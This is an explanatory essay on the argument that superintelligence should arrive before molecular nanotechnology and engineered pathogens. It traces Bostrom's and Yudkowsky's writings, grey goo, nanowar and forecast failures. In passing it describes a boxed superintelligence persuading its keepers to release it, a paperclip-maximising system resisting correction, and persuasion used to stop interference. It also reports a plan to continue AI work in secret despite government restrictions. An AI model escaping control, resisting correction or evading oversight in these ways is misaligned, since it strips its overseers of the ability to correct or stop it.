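# Superintelligence before nanotechnology and synthetic biology: the argument about the order of dangerous technologies

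## The argument and the technologies it is about

Some writers on human extinction hold that humanity's chance of survival depends in part on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. They think machines far more intelligent than people should come before machines that build with single atoms and before engineered diseases. The idea took shape around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave its best-known statement in one paragraph at the end of a brief paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in discussing whether to delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence.

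If superintelligence is feasible, he wrote, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will eventually have to face the risk of creating it. But a superintelligence could help reduce or remove other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If people create superintelligence first and survive, they may never have to face the risk from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they must survive both. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence came "with great care, as soon as possible". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already made the same comparison in a few lines to a mailing list, counting two risks if nanotechnology came first and one if superintelligence did.

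Set out in steps, with engineered pathogens included, the argument has five premises:

1. Humanity will develop each of these technologies sooner or later, if it is feasible.
2. Each of them carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.
3. An aligned superintelligence, one with goals that people would endorse on reflection, would greatly reduce the risks from the other technologies.
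4. The other technologies would not reduce the risk from superintelligence.
5. The risk from superintelligence is no greater for coming early.

Bostrom stated the first premise explicitly for superintelligence and assumed it for nanotechnology. He supported it in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), by arguing that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and some people will violate any ban. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. The first premise also excludes a third option from the comparison, never building superintelligence at all, which a cautious reader might prefer.

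The qualification "if it is feasible" matters more for nanotechnology than for anything else on the list. Physics World reported that many scientists dismissed the idea of tiny self-copying robots as science fiction. If they are right, the argument loses its main example and has to rest on engineered pathogens and on dangers nobody has yet thought of. The 2003 paragraph includes pathogens only under the phrase "many others".

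Bostrom noted an exception to premise 4 in the 2002 paper, in a section on choosing the order of inventions. Nanotechnology would make uploading, which means running a particular human mind on a computer by copying the structure of the brain, much easier. Anyone who thinks uploaded people are a safer route to superintelligence than artificial intelligence therefore has a reason to want nanotechnology first. Apart from that case, he thought having nanotechnology early would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

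The fifth premise appears nowhere in the 2003 text, but the argument fails without it or something close to it. The comparison treats the risk from superintelligence as the same whenever it is built, so that risk cancels out and only the risk from nanotechnology differs between the two orders. For the same reason, the argument does not depend on superintelligence being the smaller danger. But if the builders of an early superintelligence would understand it less well than the builders of a late one, the risk does not cancel out. A weaker premise would be enough, namely that building superintelligence early adds less risk than it removes elsewhere. That premise compares two quantities, and the 2003 paper gives no figures for either.

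The paper's conclusion is already in tension with the premise, since "with great care" and "as soon as possible" conflict if care takes time. More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) made the conflict explicit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In that working paper's models, which weigh only the interests of people already alive, the probability of catastrophe at launch falls gradually as safety work continues, and the question becomes how long to wait. He kept premise 3 and still listed countering new bioweapons among the things an aligned superintelligence could do.

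### Existential risk and superintelligence

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would qualify, because humanity as a whole could recover from either. The definition also covers futures in which humanity survives, such as one under a world government that holds back all further progress and that no one can ever overthrow.

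The probabilities in this argument are subjective. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Nick Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out at the time. The same reasoning applies to doubts about nanotechnology. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that self-copying robots are possible still has a risk to weigh, though a smaller one than someone who is sure they are possible.

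Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and dealing with people. Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect, and they do badly at many things any person can do, such as holding a conversation.

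The argument depends largely on how fast and how powerful such an intellect is expected to be. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, and perhaps better than all humans together, so any technology people can now foresee, including mature nanotechnology, would follow quickly. The last stretch from roughly human-level machines to full superintelligence might itself take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might also have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text channel to the outside might not help, since it could talk its keepers into letting it out. If he was right about both speed and power, a friendly superintelligence could deal with almost any other danger, and a hostile one would be the worst danger of all. Premises 2 and 3 also rely on this speed and power.

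Which of the two outcomes people get depends on the system's goals. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. A system is aligned, or "friendly" in the early texts, if its goals lead it to act as people would want on reflection. A system can be highly intelligent without having good goals. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Well-meaning programmers could build such a system by mistake. Bostrom also said that the builders might make the system serve only themselves, or that it might bring about a world that looks desirable beforehand but turns out to have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

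He also offered a reason to think that success would last. A system whose goal is X will see that changing its goal to Y would make X less likely, so it will not make the change. By this reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, or at least would not deliberately give up its friendliness. He limited the point to systems with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have. The reasoning also applies to the paperclip maker, which would strongly resist correction. The first attempt therefore has to be right, which is hard to reconcile with rushing to build a superintelligence.

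### Assemblers, grey goo and active shields

This argument is about "molecular nanotechnology", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and not about most of what is called nanotechnology today. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of complex structures to atomic precision with programmable machines called assemblers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes it from carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and other existing products. Nobody has built a fairly general assembler, which Bostrom describes as using a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy to produce a wide range of three-dimensional objects with every atom in its intended place.

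An assembler that can make a wide range of objects might be able to make another assembler. The original danger comes from this self-replication, because the number of assemblers would grow exponentially for as long as raw material lasted. If they could use living matter as raw material, growth could continue until they had consumed the biosphere. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as grey goo, though *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, prefers the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole ecosystem.

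Grey goo properly means an accident, which is the less worrying case. Bostrom listed several ways responsible engineers could prevent it: avoiding self-replication, making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keeping them in sealed environments, or designing them so that almost any copying error stops them working. Drexler later argued, in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines at all, and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. According to the press release on that paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix thought that runaway replication could only happen if people set out to build it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of goo had drawn attention away from serious issues,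 including strategic competition.

These safeguards would not stop a regime or terrorist group that wanted to cause a disaster, because it would leave them out. A general assembler would also need neither the rare isotopes nor the large, visible factories that give nuclear weapons programmes away. Drexler proposed defending against hostile replicators with an active shield, a worldwide system that would act like an immune system. Bostrom judged that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a working shield. An attacker needs only one design that works, while the defenders have to stop all of them everywhere. He therefore expected a vulnerable period between the arrival of the weapon and the deployment of an adequate defence, during which the only protection would be to keep the technology from people who would misuse it.

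Even people who took nanotechnology seriously disagreed about shields. In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that shields against military replicators were a pipe dream. Anders Sandberg (1999), who was analyzing the question, replied that effective attackers and effective immune systems both looked hard to build. Neither had more than a preliminary argument.

In 2002 Bostrom worked through a case that shows most clearly how bad the vulnerable period might be. In it, a leading laboratory has just built the first assembler. Most of the research behind it is public, so other laboratories will soon follow, and designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet. He thought the only option was to limit the use of assemblers everywhere, with thorough monitoring, until defences were in place. Countries that refused to join would face pressure and then force, including a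 preemptive attack if nothing else worked. The argument for developing superintelligence first is appealing partly because this alternative is so unattractive.

A shield that stopped terrorists would still leave the danger of nanowar, the large-scale military use of molecular nanotechnology by states. Bostrom relied on a paper by Mark Gubrud, who had argued in 2000 that nanotechnology would be less stable than nuclear weapons in two respects. Each rival would have overriding incentives to keep adding to its arsenal and to strike first in a crisis. Two evenly matched powers would then arm as fast as they could until a crisis came and one attacked. Seeing this in advance might not prevent it, since the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

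### Engineered pathogens

Self-replicating organisms already exist, so the open question in biology, unlike in nanotechnology, is how far people can alter them. Bostrom wrote in 2002 about genetic engineering; the wider field of designing and building new biological parts and organisms is now called synthetic biology. He feared that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might one day create a virus able to destroy humanity. As evidence that the danger did not require bad intentions, he cited a 2001 report that Australian researchers looking for a way to control pests had accidentally made a far deadlier form of mousepox, a virus that does not affect humans.

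He was as worried by the publication of that work as by the virus. The results went into the open literature, and he could not see how open research programmes would contain dangerous information in biology or nanotechnology. Genetic medicine would also bring better vaccines and cures, but nothing guaranteed that defence would keep pace with offence. He thought nanomedicine, medicine with molecular machines, might eventually end the worry about biological weapons. So the order in which these two technologies arrive also matters, because nanotechnology could protect against the dangers of biotechnology.

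These two dangers are still paired, although the debate that first paired them is over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a research paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, lists bioweapons and nanotechnology together, now as destructive technologies that such progress might bring.

### The ranking of 2002

Bostrom called scenarios of sudden extinction "bangs" and ranked them roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third scenario was that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, and grey goo sixth. Unforeseen dangers, physics experiments gone wrong, natural disease, asteroid or comet impact, and runaway global warming followed, in that order.

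Nanotechnology was first on the list, so it is easy to see why a protector against it looked so attractive. But the ranking is weak evidence. He offered it as a basis for discussion and said he was not asserting it firmly. It also doesn't include probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the first risk is ten times as likely as the fourth or only slightly more likely. The only figure on the subject is his opinion that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent.

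Fourth place also understates how much he feared from superintelligence, because the list covers only extinction. Under a separate heading, for futures in which a technologically enhanced civilisation arises but achieves very little of what was possible, he again named a superintelligence with faulty goals, and added a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its values on everyone else. He thought the scenarios under that heading had substantial probability. There is no combined ranking that shows where superintelligence stands with these included. He said a direct estimate would depend partly on how likely superintelligence was to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he put no number on that either.

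## The first plan to build AI before nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave dates and a plan of action, which Bostrom's 2003 paragraph did not. He used "Singularity" to mean the use of technology to create an intelligence greater than human, and he wanted a small group of enthusiasts to bring it about before anyone could fight a war with molecular nanotechnology. The group would win by creating an AI, and to avoid losing it had to "outrace nanotechnology". By losing he meant any event that killed all intelligent life in the solar system, though he would have counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

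He planned to win with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He doubted that a private team could build one fast enough, so he proposed an open-source AI system that would first help ordinary programmers find bugs and cut costs, and would attract an industry whose improvements would feed back into the project. At the end, a small group would run the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers. He guessed that the work could start with about $100,000, with $300,000 on hand to keep it going for three years.

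Much of the plan lasted only a few months. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the document obsolete because he now thought a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. He changed the method but kept the same reason for hurrying.

### Why nanoweapons looked worse than nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky feared a different danger by the end of 1999, but his deadline stayed roughly the same. Late in 1998 he expected grey goo to destroy humanity a few years after 2000, according to a message of his that Billy Brown, a frequent opponent in these debates, quoted back to him. By November 1999 he no longer worried about grey goo, because he thought any half-competent designer could avoid it. He now feared nanowar, having concluded from histories of the two world wars that states in a real war use every weapon they have.

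In January 1999 Yudkowsky based his case against nanoweapons on four differences from nuclear weapons: they would be more destructive, harder to detect in development, better suited to a first strike, and more rewarding to whoever used them. Nuclear deterrence, or mutual assured destruction, works only if each side can still hit back after an attack. If a first strike could disarm the other side, each would have a reason to strike first. Hidden development makes this worse, because a country might not learn that it had fallen behind until too late. He therefore expected deterrence to fail. He also thought that a nuclear power might attack a rival close to success, so the danger could begin before anyone had a working nanoweapon.

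These ideas came from a small circle. Drexler described the technology and estimated when it would arrive. Much of the argument about war took place on the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people who hoped technology would overcome humanity's biological limits. Yudkowsky argued there that nanotechnology would favour attack over defence even more than nuclear weapons do, in part because an attacker could also use nuclear weapons against an active shield. Brown thought good missile defences would make an attack difficult, but conceded that a determined attacker would eventually land a bomb, so people would have to move into space or live deep underground.

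Yudkowsky called only one analysis even "halfway sane", Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Bostrom later also used Gubrud's argument about arms races. In that argument, according to an extract archived by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, the evenly matched rivals would have automated military production. They would gain an advantage by striking first once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space. Several countries might join the race, and their older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

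Gubrud reasoned from incentives, and Yudkowsky could not describe the steps from an assembler to a war. He admitted in the Plan that he did not know what stages nanotechnology would pass through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He found it hard to imagine even his own reaction. He still projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world unless someone intervened.

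Yudkowsky came closest to a concrete scenario in August 1999, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which asked what would happen if Zyvex, a company working towards assemblers, succeeded. He expected the United States government to confiscate the technology unless Zyvex could keep it secret, which he thought unlikely. The government would then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret itself, and if the secret leaked, someone might launch a preemptive nuclear strike. He thought the only possible outcomes were dictatorship and nanowar.

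He did not try to slow nanotechnology down. He could only hope to influence researchers who would listen to him, and he thought they were probably the least dangerous people to have it. If they stopped, he wrote, nanotechnology would go to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex. He could not control when nanotechnology arrived, so he could only hope to change when AI did.

### How the dates produced a deadline

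Yudkowsky compared the technologies by what he called their "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates. A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first and sped it up.

He began with a prediction that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, which *Wired* magazine had attributed to Drexler in 1995. He adjusted it for later developments and gave a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, and a 50 per cent chance by 2012. After reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the 50 per cent date to 2010 or earlier. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading in 2040.

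On those figures, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. Yudkowsky thought people could close that gap because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up. He thought they could not close the thirty-year gap for uploading, which was also harder to accelerate. He therefore chose AI and set a deadline of 2010, preferably 2005. He did not claim that this was the most likely date. He allowed that both fields might move more slowly, but he didn't want to count on having until 2020.

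The dates were guesses. Yudkowsky had credited the one for uploading, 2040, to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. When a list member called den Otter replied that the paper contained no such estimate, Yudkowsky checked and agreed, though he still thought he remembered reading 2040 somewhere. Den Otter also objected that uploading would not take until 2040 if assemblers arrived in 2015. Yudkowsky accepted this too and gave new estimates, counted from the first assembler: three months for military replicators, six months for spacecraft, a year for shields against accidental goo, two years for a lunar colony and four years for uploading. He still ruled out any shield against military goo.

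In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it", and probably less. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, but expected nanowar before 2015. Even his most optimistic date for his own AI project, 2006, was later than his earliest date for nanowar, 2003. Because the two ranges overlapped, he hoped AI could still come first if his project went very well and nanotechnology did not.

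### Choosing between two futures

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". Its formal version is ordinary expected-value reasoning. For each action, one multiplies the value of every possible future by its probability, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. He gave probabilities for two example actions but no values for the futures, so the table uses illustrative values of +1 for a Singularity, either −1 or 0 for nanowar, and 0 for a future with neither.

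| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither | Total if nanowar is −1 | Total if nanowar is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Action B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.45 |

Action B lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten. It is the better choice if nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. Someone who counts nanowar only as a missed opportunity will choose Action A.

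The "neither" column complicates the comparison because Yudkowsky did not believe such a future could last. He called life as we know it "meta-unstable": it would end when people either destroyed themselves or invented better minds. If *q* is the chance that a "neither" future eventually leads to a Singularity, the final chance of a Singularity is 0.50 + 0.20*q* under action A and 0.45 + 0.35*q* under action B. The two are equal when *q* is one third. With *q* at 0.30, his own upper estimate of humanity's chances, the chance is higher under A, at 0.560 compared with 0.555. With *q* at 0.40, it is higher under B, at 0.59 compared with 0.58.

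His rule for cases like this was that navigation is the wrong tool if small changes in the assumptions change the advice. He said that he had never done the arithmetic himself and that getting relative sizes right to within a factor of ten was enough. So the formalism gave the Plan little support. The case for hurrying depended on his belief that nanowar was very likely and close, and therefore on the dates.

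### Any kind of Singularity

Bostrom's version of the argument depends on the superintelligence having good goals. Yudkowsky had not yet made this a condition when he wrote the Plan. He wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity it got, and that making destruction less likely and better minds more likely had to take priority over any preference among those minds.

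In October 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity at between 10 and 60 per cent. On another occasion he called it a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but thought this chance ten times larger than that of all the other happy outcomes combined. He reasoned that goo would certainly eat you, whereas a "Power", his word for a superintelligent being, might be benevolent. In March 1999 he concluded that people should create an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

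Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and thought a person might escape it by going to Mars, whereas nobody could escape a hostile Power. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost no matter what it took, until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all sabotage one another, and each person's chance of winning would be one in six billion. This is a good answer to den Otter's private ambition, but it doesn't address his comparison of the two dangers. Someone could agree that a hostile Power was the greater danger and want a slower, more careful project on behalf of everybody.

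In the same October message, Yudkowsky explained why he did not want such a project. He wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, this would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, not because people had made a heroic effort to overcome resistance. If so, extra years of safety work would achieve nothing. This defends the argument's missing fifth premise, that superintelligence is no more dangerous if it comes early. The defence depends on the claim that effort makes no difference, for which he gave little support beyond the thought that human and artificial minds were "made of fundamentally the same stuff".

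The deadline also shaped how he wanted to run the project. He worried that directors of the future institute would lose their nerve at the last moment or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, so he wanted to leave the final decisions to the engineers who understood the AI best. He also wanted the project to be ready to move abroad or continue in secret if governments restricted AI research.

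Yudkowsky sometimes doubted his own position. In the August message, he wondered whether any technology able to save the world would be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a seed AI would jump so sharply from below human intelligence to far above it that nobody would have time to misuse the stages in between. The Singularity Institute adopted the mission of creating a "Friendly" self-improving AI at its founding in 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2004, Yudkowsky was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

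### If nanotechnology came first

If nanotechnology arrived before AI, Yudkowsky's first priority was to keep some people alive in survival stations, most likely in space. A station would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a viable culture, be built before military nanotechnology, and stay clear of the fighting. He argued that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, someone would eventually write an AI.

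The stations would come too late by his own timetable, which put military replicators three months after the first assembler and spacecraft six months after it. He proposed to narrow the gap by designing the stations in advance, but that alone would not put people in orbit. He had also told den Otter in March 1999 that escape into space had a probability of "effectively zero". Brown gave another reason for doubt in the same debate. He argued that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people if its technology is to advance.

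Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI, which researchers would design in advance and run once nanotechnology had produced far more powerful computers. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He believed Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov only two, so it was roughly a billionth as clever but fast enough to win. A badly designed mind might likewise reach human intelligence by searching far more widely.

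In a March 2000 message to someone who hoped to prevent a nanowar, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated the computing power he would need to build AI. He needed at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, and probably 10²¹ to rely on brute force, which he equated with a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. With 10²⁴ he could evolve a population of programs. He asked the recipient to hold off nanowar for at least a couple of years after nanocomputers were invented, and to get the machines to four people, including himself. He called preventing nanowar hopeless in the long run, so this plan needed only a truce. But if military replicators came three months after the first assembler, the truce would have to hold through the most dangerous period he had described.

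His remaining ideas were more desperate. People might attach tiny devices to neurons to create someone clever enough to deal with the crisis, although medicine that works inside the body would probably arrive later than weapons that work in the open air. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected some people to survive, perhaps in Australia. He wanted to store knowledge of AI where it would outlast the war, so that AI would have a better chance in the next race.

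### What happened to the forecasts

Nobody built a seed AI in the target years, and no nanowar had happened by the end of 2015. Researchers could already move single atoms in 2000, and Yudkowsky cited the letters "IBM" spelled out in xenon atoms as a sign of how fast the field was moving. But as of October 2026 nobody has built a general assembler, and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which its supporters now often call atomically precise manufacturing, is still a proposal.

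Humanity's survival does not refute an estimate that it had a 30 per cent chance, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen often. The forecast about assemblers is harder to excuse. If the world had merely been lucky, people would have built assemblers and then refrained from using them in a war, but assemblers never arrived. Yudkowsky had given a 95 per cent chance that they would arrive between 2002 and 2020 if no other technology on his list intervened. None did before 2020, so the outcome fell outside even this very wide interval.

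The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks, made the same mistake when it forecast that microscopic killing machines would "definitely" become a risk by 2015–2020. In an undated post from about twenty years after its first conference, the Foresight Institute reversed the order and guessed that "real" AI was a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that. AI has come much closer to Yudkowsky's goal than nanotechnology has to producing assemblers.

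There are several explanations for the missing assemblers, and they have different implications for the future. The simplest, which many scientists have held, is that assemblers are impossible, or too limited in practice ever to do what Drexler described. Supporters of Drexler's idea can point to ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build things as large as whales and giant trees, but not that a machine can build almost anything to order.

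Brown's explanation in 1998 was that designing an assembler would take too much work. He thought even a fairly specialised one would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would ever get far ahead of the others. He expected humanity to have a very good chance of surviving new technologies even without an early AI. His forecast has so far been much more accurate than Yudkowsky's, although it's hard to tell whether the amount of design work is the reason. If it is, assemblers could become possible once AI can design them.

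The Foresight Institute's post attributed the delay to funding, which attracted people who cared more about getting grants than about the original goal. Most research then went into near-term products. The post said the same thing had happened in AI. If this is right, the delay was an accident of history, and a government could end it by paying for the neglected research. The explanation would be more convincing if a well-funded attempt to build an assembler had made steady progress.

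None of the three is proven, and they can all be partly true. But each removes the deadline Yudkowsky was working to. If assemblers were never going to arrive by 2010, rushing to build a seed AI by 2005 would have brought the risk from superintelligence forward without protecting anyone from nanotechnology.

### The satire and its target

A quarter-century after the Plan, a satirist retold this history in a mock appeal for funds, addressed to people who use expected-value arguments to choose between charities. The satirist begins with the 1999 forecasts, concedes that some details were wrong, and then asks the reader to consider 10⁵² possible future lives. If rushing to build a friendly AI has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them from nanobots, its expected value is a trillion (10¹²) lives. At $3,000 per life saved, the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure, donors should be willing to spend $3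 quadrillion. The satirist adds that they should be willing to spend an infinite amount, since the number of future lives might be infinite.

The author then claims to have at least one chance in 10⁴⁸ of personally building the AI in ten or twenty years, for $1 million a year. One chance in 10⁴⁸ of saving 10⁵² lives is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million at the same price per life, which more than covers twenty years of funding. The joke is that nobody could show the chance is smaller, and that any invented probability can justify the spending when the prize is large enough.

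The best reply is that Yudkowsky never multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. He thought everyone alive had at least a 70 per cent chance of dying, probably within about fifteen years, and anyone who believed that would have reason to act without considering the distant future. His own rule against advice that depends on small changes in the numbers would also have excluded the satirist's calculation, in which adding a few zeros to the odds turns a good use of money into a waste.

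The reply justifies the method but not the 70 per cent figure, which came from a few papers, a magazine quotation and a mailing list. Readers can't check that figure, just as they can't check the satirist's one in 10⁴⁸. One respondent to the satire, who takes the risks of AI seriously, thought that informal arguments of this kind often seem to have the authority of mathematics because they use mathematical ideas. Yudkowsky's estimate seems to be an example. He stated the probability of nanowar as a number, but he had no record of successful forecasts to support it and no model of how the war would start.

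## How a superintelligence was supposed to remove the other dangers

The case for building superintelligence first depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that an aligned superintelligence would greatly reduce the risks from the other technologies. Early supporters wrote little about how it would do this. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could advise people on policy and would speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. In 2003 he said only that a superintelligence could help people "reduce or eliminate" other existential risks.

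Advice and faster research might reduce a risk, but they could hardly eliminate it. Eliminating it would require stopping people from building or using the weapon at all. Bostrom called a body with that much power a singleton, a term he introduced in an appendix on a different problem. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. He thought a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could be one. Faster defence, better advice and control by a singleton require very different things of the machine and the people around it, and both defence and advice are weak without some control.

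### Faster defence

The danger grows with the length of the vulnerable period. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance that someone destroys civilisation in each year without an active shield. The chance of surviving twenty years is then 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the total risk is about 33 per cent. If a superintelligence cuts the period to one year, the risk falls to 2 per cent.

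Even a month matters a little, since each month at this rate carries a risk of about 0.17 per cent. Bostrom (2019) used the same reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* against scientists who say that somebody else will invent a dangerous technology anyway. He wrote that a one-month delay could be important if the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are in place.

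But a superintelligence that speeds up research on shields could also speed up research on replicators. In 2002 Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless responsible countries make them and so gain a lead over potential enemies. By that rule, speeding up nanotechnology in general would not by itself improve security.

The rule is too strict here, because speeding up attack and defence equally still shortens the gap between them. Suppose that after the first assembler, a destructive replicator takes two years to develop and a shield takes 22, leaving a vulnerable period of 20 years. If a superintelligence makes all this work 20 times faster, the replicator takes about five weeks and the shield about thirteen months, so the vulnerable period falls to one year.

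Whether the shorter period is safer depends on where the yearly risk comes from. If it comes from the number of fanatics, or from the chance of a crisis between states in any given year, fewer years mean less risk. If it comes from the research, so that each new weapon design adds another chance of disaster, the speed-up puts twenty years of risk into one year and the total is still 33 per cent. The arms race that Gubrud described looks more like the second case, since automated factories would let the rivals arm faster too. Even so, the shorter period in this example is safer unless the risk in that single year rises to more than sixteen times its old level.

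A harder problem is that defence takes more than research. Somebody has to build the shield all over the world, and governments have to let it operate on their territory. If these steps take five of the 22 years and cannot be shortened, the shield takes almost six years even with a superintelligence, and the risk over the vulnerable period is about 11 per cent. Deployment is easier for the attacker, because a replicator spreads by itself.

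An adequate defence might also be impossible. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that there may never be a technology that protects against nuclear weapons. A world without such protection would stay vulnerable permanently, and a risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to 87 per cent over a century. There is some evidence of this problem in biology, where the modified mousepox virus killed half of the vaccinated mice. A superintelligence might design a much better vaccine, but nobody has shown that a good defence exists against every pathogen or replicator that someone could design.

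The best reason to expect defence to gain more than attack is that only the defenders might have a superintelligence. In the original example, attackers working at human speed would need two years to make a replicator, while the defenders would have their shield in thirteen months, so there would be no vulnerable period. But someone would have to keep the superintelligence and any copies away from everybody who might misuse it.

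Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favours open development, was less worried about access. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) conceded that a dictator or the terrorist group ISIS could copy an open-source AI program and do terrible things with it, but he suspected that such groups would advance much more slowly than the international community of developers. That may be true of building AI, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because the slower side may need to succeed only once. So if the case for faster defence depends on exclusive access, it already depends on a good deal of control.

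### Advice on policy

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than people at predicting the results of a policy and at finding the best means to a given end. People who could not decide how to value the possible outcomes could ask it to estimate what they would think if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to deliberate. Such an adviser might warn of a weapon years in advance, or devise a treaty on nanotechnology that rival powers would prefer to sign.

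This would help most if disasters came from ignorance, but the history of nuclear weapons suggests that they often do not. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, urged the United States to demonstrate its bomb over an unpopulated area before using it on a city. After the war, many of the scientists who had built it wanted international control of atomic energy. Neither piece of advice had much effect. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and, Bostrom estimated, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, which he blamed on the lack of a global authority that could enforce a treaty.

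A superintelligent adviser might have found an agreement that the diplomats missed. States sometimes act on expert warnings, as when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone. But no country gave up a decisive weapon by signing that treaty.

Governments also act slowly, even if the adviser thinks quickly. Bostrom pointed out that countries need time to understand why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions to carry it out. Domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Leaders also have less power to act on good advice than people tend to think. Goertzel's example was Barack Obama's difficulty in closing the prison at Guantanamo Bay.

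Good advice to one government can be bad for everyone else. If a new weapon really made a first strike safe, an adviser loyal to one side might correctly tell that side to attack. Advice would make the world safer only if the adviser cared about all the countries involved and their governments believed that it did.

A superintelligence might get round these obstacles by being extremely persuasive. Bostrom listed persuasion as one way it might stop anyone from interfering with its goals. But if it could talk every government into accepting a treaty, those governments would no longer be making much of a decision, and the superintelligence would in practice be in control rather than advising them.

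### Control and the vulnerable world

Bostrom made his fullest case for control in 2019, and he did not base it on superintelligence. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he attributed this to luck rather than careful policy.

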